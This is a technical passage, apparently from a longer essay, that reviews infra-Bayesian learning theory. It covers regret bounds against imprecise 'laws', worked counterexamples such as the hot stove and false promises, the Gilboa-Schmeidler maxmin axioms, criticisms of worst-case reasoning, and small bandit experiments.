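The first row has an extra factor of $H$ only because Appel and Kosoy scale rewards so that an episode's total is at most about 1. When both bounds use the same reward scale, the new one is smaller once $T$ exceeds $S^7A$. For 10 states and 4 actions, that is 40 million episodes if the hidden constants are equal. In the second row, the new bound matches the classical theory of linear bandits, where regret also grows in proportion to the dimension.

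The agent doesn't have to learn the whole law for the episodic bound to hold. Appel and Kosoy replace each law with a weaker one that consists of a recommended action for each state and a single inequality about that action's results. The weaker law is true whenever the original is, and low regret against it implies low regret against the original.

#### Why not compare with the best policy in hindsight?

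Regret against the best policy in hindsight can be exponentially large in the length of an episode. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) gives a simple example. In each episode the opponent plays $H$ random bits, and the player scores 1 for matching the last one. There is nothing to learn, and every player scores 1/2 on average. But a policy written afterwards can use the first $H-1$ bits to recognise the episode, then play the last bit from the record. If the number of episodes $T$ is less than $2^{H-2}$ (about 268 million for $H=30$), this policy scores at least 3/4 on average, so the player's regret is at least $T/4$. The minimax value of the game is 1/2, so the player has no regret relative to that value.

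Tian and colleagues proved the theorem that Appel and Kosoy cite, in which the rival policy needs no memory. The opponent sets up a combination lock with a secret string of $H$ bits, and the player gets the high reward only by entering every bit correctly. The opponent scrambles the intermediate states at random in each episode, so the player learns nothing until the end. The player has to search through $2^H$ combinations, and its regret in hindsight grows in proportion to $T$ until $T$ is of order $2^H$. An opponent could also change the combination every episode, and then no policy would open the lock often. The minimax value already allows for such an opponent, so the player can have low regret relative to that value without finding the combination.

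The minimax value depends on whether the opponent sees the player's action before responding. Murphy does in Appel and Kosoy's episodic problem, while Tian and colleagues' opponent moves at the same time as the player. In the bit-guessing game from an earlier section, the guaranteed reward is 0 if Murphy sees the guess first and 1/2 if the moves are simultaneous. Liu and colleagues point out that Appel and Kosoy therefore measure regret against a weaker benchmark, and that their bound doesn't carry over to simultaneous moves. So the results in the table's first row aren't fully comparable.

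Liu and colleagues prove a bound of order $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AT}$ for simultaneous moves, where $S$ now counts the states of all steps together. Their benchmark is also stricter than the ordinary minimax value, because the opponent it assumes may use only action probabilities that the real opponent used in some episode. If the real opponent never changes its policy, the benchmark equals the value of the best policy in hindsight.

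#### The cost of computing

Neither of the $\sqrt T$ bounds for episodic problems, one from Appel and Kosoy and the other from Liu and colleagues, comes with an efficient algorithm. Both papers leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve such a bound. Liu and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for every possible table of future losses on a fine grid, up to $(HT+1)^S$ tables. With ten steps, one state at each step and 1,000 episodes, that is about $10^{40}$ tables. Tian and colleagues' algorithm has the weaker $T^{2/3}$ bound, but it stores only a few numbers for each state and action and updates them after every step.

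## What the guarantee implies when the environment is not hostile

Most environments contain nobody who wants the agent to lose. A policy with low regret against a law still has a guarantee in any of these environments that obeys the law, because the agent's expected loss there is at most its expected loss against Murphy.

### From the worst case to the actual case

Suppose the actual environment $\mu$ obeys the law $\Theta$, and let $v(\Theta)$ be the minimax loss under that law. The worst-case expected loss is a maximum over all environments that obey $\Theta$, and $\mu$ is one of them. So

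$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\mu}[L_\gamma] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\Theta(\pi)}[L_\gamma] \;=\; v(\Theta) + \mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi,\Theta).$$

If the regret is small, the agent loses at most slightly more than $v(\Theta)$, whatever else is true of $\mu$. The agent's hypotheses must include the law, but they need not include $\mu$, which may be far too complex for the agent to represent.

Suppose a law sets every even-numbered bit of a string to 0 and lets Murphy choose the odd bits, and the agent guesses each bit, losing 1 for each error. By guessing 0 at even positions, the agent can limit its errors to half the bits, even if Murphy chooses the odd bits after seeing its guesses. Any policy with low regret against this law is therefore wrong on at most about half the bits of every such string, even if no computable rule produces the odd bits.

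An environment usually obeys several laws at once. The bound holds for each of them, so, as Appel and Kosoy point out, the agent does at least about as well as the most favourable true law on its list allows. But the bound does not require the agent to combine the laws. Suppose every even bit is 0 and every third bit is also 0. A policy could guess 0 at even positions and 1 elsewhere, and switch to guessing 0 at multiples of three only if an even bit turned out to be 1. This policy has low regret against each of the two laws, yet it may be wrong half the time on a string that obeys both. If the list also contains the combined law, the agent has to reduce its errors to a third of the bits.

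Learning theory also deals with environments outside the list through agnostic guarantees. Under such a guarantee, the learner does nearly as well as the best strategy in some class, whatever the environment. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) present laws as an alternative, because agnostic guarantees are hard to obtain for almost anything beyond learning from labelled examples. They also explain why two learners who play each other can't easily avoid opponents outside their lists. Each may assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class, but a strategy that does well against the whole class may lie outside it, in which case at least one learner's assumption is false.

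Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm runs in polynomial time and has regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, when each law is a set of linear equations and the actions and outcomes each fill a ball. If the outcomes instead fill a simplex, the set of probability distributions over a finite set, the problem is NP-hard, and even finding the best action under a known law is hard.

### What a classical guarantee allows

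An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis describes one environment completely, so low regret against it does not bound the loss in any other environment. David Matolcsi gives an example in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. Action X incurs no loss and action Y incurs some, whatever the agent observes, so the agent should always play X. Its hypotheses are all bandits, in which the observations 0 and 1 have fixed probabilities for each action. It plays Y as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, then plays X forever once the pattern breaks.

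Under every hypothesis on the list, the pattern soon breaks. The agent plays Y at most about 2.2 times in expectation, so its regret tends to zero as $\gamma$ tends to 1. But if the observations do alternate forever, the agent never stops playing Y.

The difficulty remains even if the agent considers every environment with finitely many states, including one that alternates. The policy can then have a different trigger, such as a sequence with a 1 at every square-free position and a 0 everywhere else. (A number is square-free if no square greater than 1 divides it, so 6 is square-free but 12 is not.) No environment with finitely many states is likely to produce this sequence for long, so the mistake hardly adds to the regret.

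Matolcsi finds the alternating example contrived, since it's unclear why anyone would end up with such a policy. But it does show that low regret on the list isn't enough for good behaviour off it. The trigger also follows a short rule that a real environment might follow, so an agent could meet it in practice.

### The square-free sequence under a law

Now let each 1 be a bad bit that adds 1 to the agent's loss, and let playing Y add a further 0.1. The agent's list includes a law that forbids bad bits at multiples of 4 and multiples of 9 and lets Murphy choose any bit elsewhere. The law needs only 36 states to track the position modulo 36.

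One position in three is a multiple of 4 or 9, so Murphy can put bad bits at the other 2/3. The minimax policy always plays X and loses about 0.667 a turn. The square-free sequence also obeys the law, because no square-free number is a multiple of 4 or 9. It has bad bits at $6/\pi^2$ of all positions, or about 0.608. If Murphy produces it, he gives up about 0.059 bad bits a turn but triggers a mistake that adds 0.1 a turn to the agent's loss. The agent then loses about 0.708 a turn, so its regret is at least 0.041 however long it runs, which can't happen to a policy that learns this law.

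The bound from the start of the section gives the same threshold without reference to Murphy's motives. In the square-free environment, the agent loses 0.608 a turn on the bits whatever it does. Its total loss is at most 0.667 a turn plus its regret, which leaves about 0.059 a turn for mistakes.

This is a limit on the average cost of mistakes, so a milder failure mode can survive. An agent that plays Y on every second turn when it sees the square-free sequence adds only 0.05 to its loss, and the law with 36 states doesn't exclude that. A more detailed law does:

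| Bad bits forbidden at multiples of | States needed | Share open to Murphy | Bad bits he gives up per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no restriction) | 1 | 1 | 0.392 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.750 | 0.142 |
| 4, 9 | 36 | 0.667 | 0.059 |
| 4, 9, 25 | 900 | 0.640 | 0.032 |
| 4, 9, 25, 49 | 44,100 | 0.627 | 0.019 |

For any environment $\mu$ that obeys $\Theta$, let $v(\mu)$ be the smallest expected loss that any policy could have in it. Then

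$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\mu}[L_\gamma] - v(\mu) \;\le\; \big[v(\Theta)-v(\mu)\big] + \mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi,\Theta).$$

The left side is the extra loss that the agent's mistakes cause in the actual environment. The bracket is the gap between the worst loss the law allows and the lowest loss that was possible. Learning reduces the regret but not this gap, which shrinks only if the list contains a law that fits the environment more closely.

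The bracket is large in the alternating environment if the list contains only infra-bandits. Under a law that caps the probability of a bad bit at 0.99, Murphy can keep the alternating pattern going for at most about 200 turns on average, so the failure mode adds almost nothing to the regret against that law. He can sustain the pattern only under a law that lets him make bad bits almost certain, and he would then rather make nearly every bit bad. To trigger the mistake he would have to give up half the bad bits, so the guarantee allows any mistake that adds less than 0.5 to the loss per turn. Adding a two-state law that forbids bad bits at odd positions to the list would close the gap completely.

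Matolcsi thinks the main hope of infra-Bayesian learning is that a list of laws short enough for the agent to handle might still fit every environment the agent is likely to meet closely enough to rule out serious failures. He calls the direction promising, but nobody has shown which laws the list would need.

### Doing as well without learning the rule

Low regret doesn't require an agent to learn that every fourth bit is 0, even after it has seen millions of bits that follow this rule.

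Suppose the agent has to guess the bits of the square-free sequence, and its list contains the law that every fourth bit is 0. An agent that relied on this law alone could be sure of a quarter of its guesses. A policy with low regret must therefore be right at least about a quarter of the time, which rules out always guessing the opposite of the sequence.

But the agent could guess 1 every time. It would be wrong at every fourth position and still be right on 60.8% of the bits. Murphy doesn't need this habit, because the law lets him make the agent wrong on 75% of the bits in other ways. The more detailed laws in the table don't help either, since they all guarantee less than 40% correct guesses.

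Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm deliberately leaves some regularities unlearned. Suppose a city's residents drive to either the beach or the cinema, in proportions that may change from day to day. If the split is always even, a city planner can't tell whether it is fixed or just hasn't changed yet. Kosoy and Pathak observe that a learner needn't settle such questions while the adversary doesn't use his freedom. Their algorithm revises its estimate of the law only when the average outcome differs enough from earlier outcomes. This happens at most about $\log T$ times in $T$ turns, and each revision adds regret of order $\sqrt T$.

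### A false promise

In Matolcsi's next example, the agent follows the best possible policy for its prior, so it has no arbitrary failure mode. A bad bit again adds 1 to the loss, and playing Y adds 0.1. The agent's actions don't affect the bits, but it doesn't know this, and under some of its hypotheses playing Y leads to fewer bad bits later.

The agent experiments and finds no connection. Then it notices that the bits spell out a promise in Morse code that it will get 1,000 turns of good bits if it plays Y until turn 1,000. It complies, but the reward doesn't come. The bits then spell out an apology for the lie and a promise of 10,000 good bits if the agent plays Y until turn 10,000.

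Whether the agent complies again depends on its prior. Suppose it gives a fairly high probability to each hypothesis of the form "these messages appear until turn $10^n$, and then the promise comes true", and every other hypothesis makes Morse code very unlikely. After a few repetitions of a new message, the agent gives its promise a probability of at least 1/2. At turn $t$, it compares a cost of 0.1 now with an even chance of avoiding a loss of 1 at about turn $10t$, so it plays Y as long as

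$$\tfrac12\,\gamma^{9t} > 0.1, \qquad\text{or roughly}\qquad t < \frac{\ln 5}{9(1-\gamma)} .$$

At $\gamma = 0.99999$ this is about 17,900 turns. Those turns carry about 16% of the total loss's weight at any $\gamma$ close to 1, so a longer horizon doesn't make the mistake negligible. The list contains no traps, since every promise covers a limited number of turns, and the agent can learn every hypothesis on it. The agent still fails because the list doesn't include the environment whose promises keep proving false.

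An infra-Bayesian agent can make the same mistake if its prior favours laws that force Murphy to send such messages and keep his word. Murphy would have made every bit bad if he could choose freely, so the agent concludes that one of these laws must bind him. Suppose half the bits in the messages are bad. The agent loses 0.6 on a turn when it plays Y, which is well below the limit of 1 under a law that doesn't constrain the bits. A law that requires at least 50 good bits in every 100 turns would help, if the messages satisfy it. Its minimax loss is about 0.5, and the bits alone already cause that much loss, so an agent that learned this law couldn't keep taking further losses from false promises over a fixed share of its life.

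The prior in this example is strange. A Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to sequences that a short program can produce, might avoid the problem in the classical theory too. Matolcsi cites a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that a predictor with a version of this prior learns that the even bits of a string are 0, even if the odd bits follow no computable rule. If each even bit is 0 only with probability 80%, nobody knows whether the predictor always learns the right probability. The theorem also doesn't cover agents whose actions might affect the bits. It still weakens the case for laws somewhat, because it shows that a Bayesian learner can sometimes pick out a regularity from surroundings it can't model, but the corresponding guarantee for laws takes one line to prove.

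### Good fortune and the hot stove

The original hope was that an agent could learn that a hot stove burns, and stop touching it, without understanding the rest of the world. Suppose each touch adds a loss of 0.1, everything else adds a loss between 0 and 1 per turn, and the agent's law describes only the stove. The minimax loss is then 1 per turn, which the agent incurs if it leaves the stove alone and everything else goes as badly as possible.

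If the actual loss from everything else is 0.95 a turn, an agent that touches the stove every turn loses 1.05 a turn, so its policy is inconsistent with low regret. If the loss from everything else is only 0.6, the same agent loses 0.7, which is well below 1, so its policy is consistent with low regret.

Matolcsi illustrates this with a story. An agent has learned that the stove burns. Rain and a stubbed toe are what it expects from Murphy. When the rain stops, the agent suspects that Murphy is luring it to the stove, and stays away. Then it finds a coin. The sunshine and the coin are together worth more to it than avoiding a burn, so they can't be a trick. The agent has no plan for a situation that Murphy would never allow, so it might as well touch the stove.

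He admits that the story is somewhat unfair because it requires luck that no law on the list explains. One proposed fix is to add laws under which the average loss from everything unrelated to the stove is at most $c$ a turn, for many values of $c$. With $c = 0.65$, touching the stove every turn in the second case would break the bound.

It is hard to say what period the average should cover. A law could require at least 35 good observations in every 100 turns, but an environment with ever longer runs of good and bad observations would eventually violate every law of this kind. An average over the agent's whole life would have to depend on $\gamma$, and laws that depend on $\gamma$ can make learning impossible, as with the stove that starts turning things to gold halfway through the agent's life. Matolcsi sees no other way to define the period.

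#### Kosoy's replies

In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Kosoy answered that an agent that touches the stove is exploring. It is testing hypotheses under which touching the stove is sometimes good, and no agent can learn without such tests. This looks foolish because the reader already knows the result. Early experiments with chemicals may have looked just as foolish, but they led to fertilisers and medicines.

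Matolcsi replied that the exploration in his story is already over, because the stove has burned the agent many times. He accepted that the problem might be unavoidable but found it weird that a change in the weather could remove the guarantee.

Kosoy agreed that low regret doesn't imply leaving the stove alone, but argued that a natural algorithm would leave it alone anyway. Her example was UCB ("upper confidence bound"), which scores each action by its average reward so far plus a margin that shrinks as the agent repeats the action, then plays the action with the highest score. In the version in Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, the margin after $n$ plays of an action is $2\sqrt{\ln N/n}$, where $N$ is the total number of turns. If touching the stove always gives a reward of −1 and leaving it alone gives 0, the agent touches it 33 times in 10,000 turns. A spell of good weather would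 make further touches less likely, because it would raise the average for leaving the stove alone.

This is a good reason to expect UCB to behave sensibly, but it concerns only that algorithm. The theory was supposed to provide guarantees for every policy with low regret.

#### Robustly optimal policies

Kosoy therefore looked for a stronger requirement. She called a policy robustly optimal for a law if it is the limit of policies that are optimal when a little noise is added to the law. The noise sometimes produces good luck that Murphy would never allow, so the policy must respond sensibly to that luck. After finding the coin, the agent would still do better to leave the stove alone. She proposed that a learning algorithm should converge to a robustly optimal policy for the true law.

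She soon wrote that this requirement "makes no sense". Several laws can be true at once, some stricter than others, and in general no policy is optimal for all of them. She considered a weaker version, in which the algorithm converges to a robustly optimal policy for the true law or some stricter one, but found that this version excludes too little.

Her example has two observations, $p$ with loss 0 and $q$ with loss 1, and two actions, $a$ with loss 0 and $b$ with loss 0.1. Under the law that permits everything, always playing $a$ is the only robustly optimal policy. But a policy that plays $b$ just after it sees $p$, and $a$ otherwise, is also optimal. Murphy can cause the loss of 0.1 only by showing $p$ instead of $q$, which gives up a loss of 1. As in the hot stove example, $p$ is the stroke of luck and $b$ is the burn. This second policy is robustly optimal under some stricter laws,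 such as one in which playing $b$ after $p$ guarantees another $p$, so the weaker requirement allows it.

A law could rule out such effects by stating that the observations don't depend on the agent's actions. Under this law and every stricter one, always playing $a$ is the only robust choice. But to express the law with states and transition sets, Kosoy would have to limit what Murphy can see, and she wasn't sure that the requirement would remain consistent. She guessed that it would if the agent could toss coins that Murphy can't see. Such coins, however, would undermine the theory's treatment of Newcomb's problem, which relies on Murphy's ability to predict the agent.

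She tentatively concluded that the agent may have to touch the stove now and then. A rich enough prior always includes some hypothesis under which touching the stove improves the rest of the world, perhaps because someone rewards agents who would do it. Only an agent with a perfect model could dismiss every such hypothesis, and nothing would ever pleasantly surprise that agent. This explains occasional touches, which a good learner makes less and less often. The regret bound is looser, and allows the agent to touch the stove on every turn as long as the loss from everything else is below 0.9.

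## Whether the worst case is the right number to minimise

The hot-stove dispute was about foolish behaviour that a regret bound doesn't rule out. Other critics object to using the worst case at all, because they see no reason to plan around the most harmful distribution a law permits when it also permits milder ones.

Kosoy's main reason for minimising the worst case is the guarantee described in the previous section. If the worst-case expected loss is small, the agent's expected loss is small in every environment that obeys the law. The best-case expected loss is only a lower bound on what the agent can expect to lose. If lever $a$ fails with a probability between 0.2 and 0.5 and lever $b$ with probability 0.4, best-case reasoning favours $a$, and the bird may lose 0.5 a turn on average.

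Kosoy has also looked for an argument from learnability, asking which ways of scoring a credal set let an agent learn natural sets of laws, such as the communicating ones. The worst case does, as does any fixed mixture of the worst and best cases. Any score that never gets worse when the set grows also works, but she finds those uninteresting because the agent can then treat nature as a collaborator. Adding the worst cases of two different rewards can make a learnable set of laws unlearnable. Nobody knows whether any other continuous score works. A proof that none does would be a new kind of justification, since the classical axioms for decisions don't involve learning.

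### The axioms behind the rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, start from a person's preferences between acts, meaning choices whose results depend on an unknown state of the world. They use two of Ellsberg's urns: urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones, and urn B holds 100 black and red balls in an unknown proportion. A correct bet on the colour of a ball pays \$100. In experiments, people don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability for urn B explains this, because black and red would each need a probability below 1/2, and the two have to add up to 1.

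Now suppose that, after a ball is drawn from urn B, a fair coin toss decides whether the person's bet is on black or on red. Her chance of winning is exactly 1/2 whatever the urn contains, so mixing the two bets hedges against her uncertainty about its contents. Under the axiom of uncertainty aversion, if she is indifferent between two acts, she likes any such mixture of them at least as much as either one.

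Standard expected utility theory rules out a preference for hedging. Its independence axiom requires that mixing two acts with the same third act never changes their ranking. If the third act is the bet on red, someone indifferent between black and red must also be indifferent between the coin toss and red. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep this requirement only when the third act gives the same result in every state, because such an act can't hedge anything.

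They add that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that an act which is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. They prove that preferences satisfy all these axioms if and only if the person ranks acts by

$$\min_{P\in C}\;\mathbb{E}_P[u],$$

for some utility function $u$ and some closed convex set $C$ of distributions. Unless she is indifferent between all acts, her preferences determine $C$ uniquely. In the proof, the weaker independence axiom implies that scaling an act's utilities, or adding a constant to them, does the same to its value. Uncertainty aversion implies that the value of a sum is at least the sum of the values. A separation theorem then shows that any such valuation is a minimum over a set of averages. The pessimism comes from uncertainty aversion, and the reverse axiom would give a maximum, which is best-case reasoning.

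The theorem doesn't determine which set to use. Someone who knows nothing about urn B but acts as if the chance of black lay between 0.4 and 0.6 satisfies every axiom. An infra-Bayesian law is a claim about the world, and its guarantee holds only if that claim is true. The axiom also relies on the coin being independent of the urn; if Murphy chose the ball after seeing the coin, the hedge would be worthless.

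### Why a Bayesian objects

A Bayesian, who keeps the full independence axiom, sees no reason for the person to pay for a coin toss between a bet on black and a bet on red, because she valued both equally and will hold one of them after the toss. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs and aversion to information. The observer who would accept a sure loss to keep the light on the box covered is an example of aversion to information.

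The essay *Knightian uncertainty* attacks the idea that the rule is cautious. A player faces one of two boxes, without knowing which, and has to open drawer A or drawer B:

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99%: lose \$1,000; 1%: gain \$99,300 (average gain \$3) | gain \$2 |
| Box 2 | 99%: lose \$1,000; 1%: gain \$99,500 (average gain \$5) | gain \$10 |

If she assigns no probabilities to the boxes and values money in proportion to its amount, the worst-case rule selects drawer A, because \$3 is more than \$2. She then loses \$1,000 ninety-nine times in a hundred. This can happen because the rule takes the worst case only over the choice of box and averages over everything else. A Bayesian who values money the same way would also open drawer A if he gave box 1 a probability above 5/6. The essay's answer is that someone who dreads losing \$1,000 should express this in her utilities,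 and an infra-Bayesian can do the same. Minimising a worst-case *expected* loss is different from avoiding bad outcomes, and anyone who adopts the rule to avoid bad outcomes has misunderstood it.

Another of the essay's examples is harder to answer. A tennis match is over, and a bettor regards the chance that a given player won as either 0 or 1, without weighing the two. She will refuse a bet at a billion to one on whichever player she likes. (She could escape by letting a hidden coin pick the player.)

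Another of the essay's objections is that such an agent must play defensively forever, even if its environment turns out to be benign. This is true of an agent with one fixed credal set, but an agent with several laws can do better. Suppose the odd bits of a string come from someone who seems to favour 1 slightly. One law puts no constraint on those bits, and another makes 1 more likely than 0. Appel expects an agent with both laws to bet on 1 occasionally, and to stop if it keeps losing.

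### Burning resources to spite Murphy

One reader of Kosoy and Appel's posts drew the stranger conclusion that if Murphy always does as much harm as he can, and harm takes energy, the agent should destroy energy before Murphy can use it. The reader imagined "entropy bombs" for this purpose.

Appel replied that Murphy only personifies a bound and is not a being who could run out of anything, and urged the reader to write down the set of permitted distributions. Doing so distinguishes two laws that could both be described as "an enemy is out there". Under the first, the agent loses everything whatever it does, which adds the same amount to every policy's loss and so doesn't affect the agent's choice. Under the second, the possible harm grows with the available energy, so burning energy helps.

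Appel worked out what happens when the agent gives this second, hostile law a prior weight $w$ and a normal law the weight $1-w$. In terms of losses, his example is:

| | Hostile law | Normal law |
|---|---|---|
| Act normally | 1 | 0 |
| Burn energy | $b_H$ | $b_N$ |

The agent averages the worst-case losses under the two laws, which gives $w$ for acting normally and $w\,b_H + (1-w)\,b_N$ for burning. It acts normally if

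$$w\,(1-b_H)\;\le\;(1-w)\,b_N .$$

The left side is what burning would save if the hostile law held, and the right side is what it would waste if the normal law held. If burning leads to the same loss $b$ under both laws, the condition reduces to $w \le b$. An agent that would lose 0.9 by burning its energy acts normally unless it gives the hostile law a weight above 0.9. Appel thought the best policy in practice would be to act normally at first and start burning only if things went badly.

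This answers the objection only because the agent has a prior. Without weights, the agent would have to consider the worst-case loss over both laws together. That loss is 1 for acting normally and the larger of $b_H$ and $b_N$ for burning its energy, so the agent would burn its energy whenever both numbers were below 1, however far-fetched the hostile law was. With a prior, the agent's behaviour can depend heavily on the weights. Appel showed that if most of its laws have the form "perform this exact sequence of actions or lose everything", the agent obeys the one with the largest weight. He noted that AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that considers every computable environment, has the same weakness.

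A reader pointed out that in the worst case he would have a stroke in the next few seconds, and that he doesn't plan for that. Kosoy gave a related answer, that another law on the agent's list can cap the probability of a stroke at a low value, and that the agent can learn this law. On her account, the agent assumes the worst only about things it cannot learn.

### Probabilities for laws but not within them

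The agent now has three layers of uncertainty. Each permitted distribution assigns probabilities to events, each law is a set of distributions without weights, and a prior assigns weights to the laws. Suppose one law allows a probability of rain from 0 to 0.25, another allows one from 0.5 to 1, and the prior weights the two laws equally. Murphy picks one value from each range, and the agent faces their average, which can be anything from 0.25 to 0.625.

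Two readers of Gelb's posts found the top layer odd. An agent uses laws because it can't put probabilities on everything that might be true, so they asked why it should be able to put probabilities on the laws.

Kosoy replied that an agent doesn't have to use a single prior. The bounds in her papers hold for every law on the list and need no prior, and an agent could also have a credal set of priors. But she thinks a single prior often makes sense, because even if the truth is too complex to be on the list, the list probably contains a law that describes part of it. One could start with a prior that favours simple hypotheses, most of which are impossible to compute with, and replace each hypothesis with a manageable law that omits some detail. The prior's weights also determine how much regret the agent tolerates against each law. Complex laws take longer to learn, so it is reasonable to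 give them less weight.

The last reading seems the safest. Several laws can be true at once, like the two laws about every second and every third bit, so their weights can't just be the probabilities that they are true. If the set of laws is learnable, an agent with plenty of time eventually learns any true law with a positive weight, so the exact weights hardly matter. But an agent that must decide today whether to burn its energy can't wait for evidence, and the weights affect its decision as a Bayesian's probabilities would. Anyone who objects that those probabilities are arbitrary can make the same objection to the weights.

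### Four rules for one field

The alternatives to the worst case are easiest to compare on a single decision. A farmer must plant one crop before she knows whether the season will be dry, mild or wet, and her law permits every distribution over the three. With made-up losses, her options are:

| Crop | Dry | Mild | Wet | Worst case | Largest regret | Half best, half worst | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
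| Millet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.50** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Beans | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.55 | **0.40** | 0.475 | 0.45 |
| Sorghum | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.50 | **0.35** | 0.43 |
| Maize | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | **0.33** |

Each of the last four columns represents a different rule, and each rule selects a different crop.

Savage's minimax regret rule compares each crop with the best crop for the season that occurs. Beans lose 0.4 more than sorghum in a dry season, 0.2 more than maize in a mild one and 0.35 more in a wet one, so their largest regret is 0.4. (Regret against a law subtracts the same minimax loss, here 0.5, from every crop's worst case, so within one law it ranks the crops as the worst case does.) Awkwardly, the choice under Savage's rule can depend on a crop the farmer wouldn't plant anyway. If sorghum seed sells out, the largest regrets become 0.3 for millet,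 0.35 for beans and 0.2 for maize, and she switches from beans to maize.

The advantage of minimax regret is that it makes more use of data. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) studies decisions about whether to adopt a treatment when even unlimited data would leave its effect uncertain within some range. It shows that, for a large class of such problems with normally distributed data, ignoring the data is optimal under the worst-case rule. If the range is wide enough, infinitely many policies are optimal under minimax regret, and all of them sometimes randomise.

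An infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case each law allows, but data can still change its behaviour because the agent also aims for low regret against every law on its list.

Leonid Hurwicz proposed a weighted average of the best and worst cases. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) describes his wider interest in all rules that depend only on these two extremes. Such rules ignore improvements in between. If a new strain of sorghum cut the loss in a mild season from 0.6 to 0.1, the best and worst cases would stay the same, so the farmer would be indifferent between the old and new strains even though the new one is never worse. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) notes that every rule in the class Hurwicz characterised conflicts with dominance in this way. The plain worst case has the same defect, which is also why a lucky agent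 may touch the hot stove.

Kosoy showed that the Hurwicz rule is a special case of the worst-case rule with a smaller credal set. Let $t$ be the weight on the worst case, $C$ the original set, and $P^*$ the distribution most favourable to the action that the Hurwicz rule selects. The smaller set contains the mixtures

$$t\,P + (1-t)\,P^*, \qquad P\in C.$$

For the farmer, $t$ is 1/2 and $P^*$ makes a dry season certain, so every distribution in the smaller set gives a dry season a probability of at least 1/2. The worst-case expected losses are then 0.5 for millet, 0.475 for beans, 0.35 for sorghum and 0.6 for maize, so sorghum is again the best choice. Kosoy presents this as a reduction, not as an argument for Hurwicz. It also shows that the optimism depends on an assumption about how likely dry seasons are. The farmer has no evidence that their probability is at least 1/2, and if it is lower,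 the limit of 0.35 isn't guaranteed.

A Bayesian who gives the three seasons equal probabilities plants maize and expects to lose 0.33. Maize has a lower expected loss than millet whenever the probability of a dry season is below 3/4, so his probabilities don't need to be exact. If he is badly wrong about that, he can lose up to 0.6, while a farmer who plants millet never loses more than 0.5. The choice therefore depends on how far anyone trusts the probabilities.

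### Two experiments with bandits

Aryal and colleagues tested this trade-off in small simulations for their 2026 workshop paper, which also contains the Newcomb experiment. They first confirmed that their infra-Bayesian agent makes the same choices as a Bayesian agent when its credal set contains a single distribution.

In the next experiment, two arms (the equivalent of the bird's levers) give a reward of 1 or 0. The first gives a 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism may pick new values every turn. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first. The second arm's regret is also at most 0.3 a turn, compared with 0.5 for the first.

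Each Bayesian agent in this comparison was certain of one corner of the permitted range, and the first arm is better in only one of the four corners (0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 for the second). Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the range would choose the second arm too. The experiment therefore shows that a Bayesian's choice depends on a prior that the intervals don't supply, but it doesn't show that a sensible prior does any worse. The infra-Bayesian agent also never learns, so it keeps pulling the second arm even after a million turns in which the first gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.4. An agent using minimax regret and a private coin would instead pull the first arm with probability 3/8, which limits its expected regret to about 0.19 a turn but lowers its guaranteed reward to about 0.36.

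The second experiment has a trap. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world that is all. In a risky world, each pull of the better-paying arm also has a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm pays more, but none for whether the world is risky. Aryal and colleagues report these total regrets for it and for Bayesian agents that always take the action with the highest expected reward:

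| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 0.04 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 9.6 | 144 | 0.04 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 609.6 | 960 | 0.65 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 0.4 | 4.8 | 0.015 |

The numbers fit runs of 100 turns and a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull. On those assumptions, each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to expected regret, which implies that the cautious agents typically pulled it once and the Bayesian with the wrong prior more than 60 times. In the safe worlds, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4, so the infra-Bayesian agent must have pulled it on about 99 of the 100 turns.

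The prior has to be quite wrong to do this damage. If an agent gives a risky world probability $r$, the higher-reward arm is worth $0.7 - 10r$ a turn on average, and the other arm is worth 0.3. A Bayesian who knows which arm is which and looks one turn ahead therefore chooses the safer arm whenever $r$ is above 0.04. Aryal and colleagues didn't include such a Bayesian with even odds on a risky world, but it would have been about as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent and had the same needless losses in the safe worlds.

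In this one small problem, caution loses 0.4 a turn if the world is safe and gains 9.6 a turn if it is risky. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends mostly on how often a designer would put the risk at 1% when it is really 99%, which the experiment can't show. It also doesn't test whether anyone can write a suitable law for a complicated environment, since the experimenters wrote both the worlds and the hypotheses. Their program handles only problems without changing states, with a finite number of outcomes and a short list of hypotheses, and they leave larger problems to future work.
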